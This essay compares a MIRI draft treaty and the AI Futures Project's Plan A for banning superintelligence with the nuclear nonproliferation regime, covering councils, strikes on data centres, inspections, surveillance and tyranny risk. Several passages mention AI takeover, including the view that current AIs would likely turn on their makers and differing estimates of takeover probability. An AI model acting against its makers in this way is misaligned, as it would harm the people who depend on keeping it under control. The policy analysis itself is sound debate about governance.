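The MIRI draft would set up an Executive Council, starting with two members, the United States and China. They could add others, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that it can respond quickly. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites, and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto anything the technical body decided.

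The technical body would have no troops. It would rely on governments for intelligence and pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also run their own checks. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on this, since neither would stake its survival on someone else's analysis.

Members outside the Council would have much less say than they have under the NPT. The Council's members could amend the agreement for everyone by agreeing among themselves, while the rest could only make suggestions. An amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. To train a medium-sized model, a Brazilian university would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on its premises, whereas IAEA inspectors have no such veto over a Brazilian reactor.

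Another draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency more like the IAEA. Under Article IV, the agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and its council could grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote. This would protect secrets better and give other countries more influence, but the United States and China would each have to trust the agency's judgment of the other.

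The MIRI draft leaves the use of force to its members. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, it may take "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the member should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It may not use these actions to change a government, take resources or annex land. The other members promise not to retaliate.

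The MIRI draft would approve in advance strikes like those the United States made on Iran in 2025, even against countries that never signed. The NPT contains no such approval, and the United States had to argue that its strikes were lawful self-defence. The draft's limits on force are better than those in the nuclear regime, and its rule against regime change would forbid the worst feature of the 2026 war. But the Council would judge afterwards whether an attack had been proportionate, and since it needs consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

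### Each country its own regulator

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what was going on, according to Rodriguez and Cox. There would be no global regulator. Chinese auditors would visit American data centres, and vice versa. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the plan, compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviet Union was spying on the American bomb project.

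Other countries would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", as Scott Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks the deal could work without them, which suggests they would have little bargaining power.

Plan A's approach to knowledge is almost the opposite of the MIRI draft's. Companies would have to publish their AI research so that foreign governments and outside experts could spot anything dangerous. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes the standard, roughly, as letting everyone see anything that one AI researcher can see. When a reader proposed security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading AI discoveries, the AI Futures Project answered that restricting speech would make it harder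 for the public to judge AI's risks, though it did not rule the idea out.

The plan has much less detail on how governments would settle a disagreement. In its scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how an AI might keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and they eventually agree to a ban. In general, governments would ban whatever most nations considered unsafe, with nations weighted by bargaining power.

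*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is only a well-informed contest of strength. International agreements are supposed to limit such contests, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but argued that even a loose arrangement with full transparency would improve on the present. The critic answered that the looseness would discourage governments from signing.

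They would have reason to hesitate, because each side would put part of its economy within the other's reach. In the passage of Plan A quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It is meant to prevent a new race from starting with far more computing power than the old one had.

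Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. He also thinks that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A country with missile submarines can wait out a false alarm because its weapons would survive an attack, but a country about to lose its data centres has to act quickly. The LessWrong critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the only evidence that an AI project had become dangerous might be the opinions of experts who disagree.

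Governments would probably still bargain under a formal procedure, as they often have in the nuclear regime. But the IAEA's reports and its board's votes at least gave them agreed facts and a recognised finding to bargain over. Plan A's transparency rules would supply the facts, but the plan has no equivalent of the board.

### When the strongest powers bind themselves

The NPT relies on its most powerful members to police a limit that they do not accept for themselves. An AI ban would require the United States and China to give up more than anyone else. This would remove part of Jaswant Singh's complaint about nuclear apartheid, because no country could lawfully keep superintelligence while denying it to others. Being bound by the ban would also give both powers a reason to keep inspections tolerable, as the United States did in the 1980s when it realised that it could not accept its own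 proposal for searching missile sites. The MIRI draft already allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive data centres.

Other countries could not punish the United States or China the way they have punished weaker states. Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either power could block one on its own territory. If the Council agreed, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. If one power suspected the other of cheating and could not inspect the site, it would have to accept the uncertainty, abandon the deal or attack a nuclear-armed state. The ban would therefore last only as long as both powers preferred it to a race.

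Kokotajlo thinks even the leading country's politicians might want limits on their own side's AI. He argues that a government can control its own warheads, but that AIs built under current conditions are more likely than not to turn on their makers. Superintelligence would also be extremely useful in a domestic power struggle, where a president cannot do much with warheads.

The LessWrong critic doubts that China would feel the need for a deal, putting the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and noting that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The Plan A author conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but thought the United States would then have more. Plan A puts the chance of governments adopting it, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 per cent.

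For smaller countries, the inequality would lie in the rules rather than in who has the weapon. India could stay outside the NPT and build a bomb, but a country that stayed outside the MIRI draft would have almost no chance of buying AI chips from members and could face attack if it built a large cluster of its own. Members would also need permission to sell it any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. This restriction would be closer to the import controls on Iraq than to the nuclear suppliers' lists.

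Leaving would be harder still. A member would have to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, other countries could still attack it for doing what the ban forbids. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they could readily find, but consider them necessary because one departure could restart the race.

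### When one failure may be fatal

The nuclear nonproliferation regime survived North Korea's building a bomb, but Scher and colleagues argue that an AI ban would have to prevent even one such failure. They consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons.

An AI ban that had to stop every attempt to cheat would require much better detection than nuclear nonproliferation does. Suppose 20 governments or groups try to cheat during the life of a ban, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average they would stop 18, which would be a good record for a nuclear regime. But the chance of stopping all 20 is only 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, inspectors would need a success rate of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5 per cent, against each one.

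To get near that figure, governments would have to search more places and act on weaker evidence, so they would also accuse more innocent people. The MIRI draft already leans toward accepting weaker evidence, since it says that anyone who develops AI in breach of the training limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. That would include a company that secretly trained a weather model larger than the limits allow. Under the draft, evidence of such an aim can justify an attack, whereas a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's board does not authorize one.

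Plan A leaves more room for failure, because it estimates that a project on hidden chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. A shorter ban also gives people fewer chances to cheat. The margin is much smaller than the nuclear regime's, though, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan.

A ban's effect on freedom depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI is. A government convinced that one hidden data centre could kill everyone would be at least as impatient with inspectors as the American government was before it invaded Iraq in 2003. It could then go to war over a threat from superintelligence that did not exist.

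### What a data-centre inspector can see

Inspectors can examine a reactor's fuel without learning anything about the homes it powers. But the chips in a data centre that may be able to train a forbidden model may also handle a hospital's records, a ministry's plans, a company's designs and someone's conversation with a chatbot within the same hour.

How much inspectors would need to see depends on what the ban covers. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data with one another when training a model than when running a finished one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let people use existing AI while preventing large training runs. Inspectors could also measure a building's electricity use, heat and network traffic. Like the IAEA's seals, these checks can show compliance without revealing what the chips are processing.

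Inspectors would see much more when somebody applied to train a new model. The MIRI draft requires applicants for medium-sized runs to show all their code and training data, which could include medical records, bank details or classified documents. Inspectors would view the data under supervision, with their access logged, and could not take copies away. The draft includes a promise to protect confidential information, but it also requires the technical body to withhold nothing from the United States and China. These provisions could conflict over a British hospital's patient records, for example, and it seems unclear which would take priority.

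Scher and colleagues mention two precedents for constant monitoring. Each American nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors, and officials must be present when slaughterhouses operate. Both industries can function under this monitoring, but neither handles the public's private correspondence.

Scher and colleagues accept that inspection would become more intrusive as AI improved. A model that could do AI research might help a secret project by answering questions, so inspectors would need to know what people were asking it. Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, so its inspectors would face this problem. A stricter limit on training could therefore mean less supervision of ordinary users, though the MIRI draft would put more pressure on researchers.

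Some AI runs outside data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check many kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. An inspector who examined a military drone's software might also learn how to defeat the drone. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between transparency and security in earlier arms control, and it would probably keep military equipment out of any early agreement.

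### The dispute over Plan A

After Plan A came out in July 2026, several critics called it an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Alexander was replying to them in Astral Codex Ten when he made the comparison with American controls on Xanax. Besides registration and inspections, the plan would eventually require chips to contain software that let either the United States or China halt them. Data centres that trained AI would have to publish basic facts about their work and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.

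Alexander guessed that these rules would make the chip industry more burdensome to work in than about 95 per cent of American industries, up from about 50 per cent now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likewise warned against equating real downsides with authoritarianism, and both are right about the factories.

The comparison with Xanax is less helpful for the data centres. Alexander mentions that American pharmacies must record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so drug control does reach individual patients. They can put up with it because the records cover only certain medicines, whereas records of what people ask an AI would cover far more of their lives.

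The LessWrong critique concentrates on this part of the plan, which it describes as tapping optical cables to give governments physical access to AI traffic in readable form. The AI Futures Project expects most of the economy to run on AI, so a government that used the taps could read the plans of almost every business and political campaign. The critic asks whether readers would accept a law giving the government physical access to every file on their computers.

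Plan A offers some privacy through "zero data retention", which means that an AI company keeps no copy of a customer's conversations. But the critic reports that the plan would cap such services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would allow up to 100 million with a partial, probabilistic guarantee and up to 100 billion with none. If all three caps were full, only about one millionth of the computing power would carry the full guarantee. The critic also points out that the plan has elaborate ways to stop governments from cheating on chips but hardly any to stop them from dropping the privacy rule.

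Alexander answers that companies already monitor what people tell chatbots. OpenAI had banned the account of a user who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, and about a dozen of its employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Another reader replied to the critic that Plan A would still be different, because the American government now has to demand records from a company and give a reason, whereas under Plan A it would have access through the hardware.

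The Plan A author who replied to the critic argued that surveillance would be worse under the likely alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The author conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing, and without its ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

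Alexander calls the ban on open-weight models a real loss of freedom. Such models let a company or a privacy-minded service run AI on machines it controls. The critic compares them to strong encryption, which protects even people who seldom use it, because wider use makes those who rely on it look less suspicious. Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods so that others could build similar models. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, describes the plan's aim as a peaceful world with many centres of power.

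Alexander is less confident about this. He worries that a government could adopt the ban and skip the sharing, and he notes that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users. A commenter on the LessWrong critique went further, arguing that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that concentrates it in whoever carries out the plan, and that they would rationally choose the second. Another participant replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than one dictator.

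The author's concession about private computing is the most useful result of the dispute, because governments could drop the most alarming part of Plan A and keep the rest. Nuclear history gives some hope that they would. West German and Japanese companies helped narrow IAEA inspections because they feared industrial espionage, and businesses that use AI would have the same fear. One commenter expected European governments to audit one another's AI services to protect their state secrets.

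Ordinary citizens might benefit from these efforts, as they did in the nuclear case, but less reliably. Taps on AI traffic would give dictators a new way to watch their people, which IAEA cameras did not. A rule that stopped China from reading American conversations would not stop either government from reading its own citizens' conversations.

### Estimates of the risk of tyranny

In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed an AI pause, estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if governments succeeded in enforcing one worldwide. The estimate was her personal judgment, not derived from a model or past cases. She based it on the belief that only something like a world government could enforce a pause, citing Barnett's argument.

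Neither proposal would create a world government, so her estimate does not apply to them directly. It fits the MIRI draft better than Plan A because, under the draft, two governments could change every member's obligations, researchers would be held accountable for their ideas, and no country could leave in practice.

MIRI argues that the race to superintelligence carries a greater authoritarian risk than a ban, because a few people at one company could end up controlling it. This assumes that superintelligence is coming soon and that its owners could make it obey them. Scher and colleagues doubt that owners could control it, since they think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. By their reasoning, the race is more likely to end in extinction than in human dictatorship, so survival is a stronger reason for their ban than freedom. The ban would also leave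 existing AI in use, including for government surveillance.

Suppose that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and that a successful ban removes the danger from superintelligence but brings a 35 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The ban is then worthwhile only if the race to build superintelligence has more than a 35 per cent chance of ending in extinction or permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, but on these assumptions that chance alone would not justify the ban.

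Belrose and a co-author put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent in 2023, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not under current conditions. Belrose and Kokotajlo could therefore agree completely about the political dangers of a ban and still disagree about whether to have one. The assumption that tyranny is as bad as extinction also favours Belrose, because people can sometimes recover from tyranny.

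### Nuclear features under the two proposals

In this table, "weakened" means that a feature would survive but restrain control less than it does in the nuclear regime.

| Nuclear feature | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Material chokepoint | Weakened: AI chips are scarce, but better algorithms reduce the number a cheat needs | Weakened: the same erosion applies, so the plan treats its limits as temporary |
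| State enforcement | Kept: members impose sanctions and use force, and the technical body has no troops | Kept: each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify |
| Narrow mandate | Weakened: the purpose is narrow, but inspectors may see private training data and question researchers | Weakened: the purpose is narrow, but governments could read most AI traffic |
| Tolerance of failure | Lost: its authors think one superintelligence could kill everyone | Weakened: a small secret project should lag for years, but a larger one could be fatal |
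| Great-power exemption | Lost: the United States and China accept the same limits as everyone else, though they control the Council | Lost: both open their data centres to each other and accept a shared ceiling on AI |
| Right to leave | Lost: a departing state must give up its large chip clusters and can still face attack | Weakened: either power can end the deal, but would lose its new data centres abroad |
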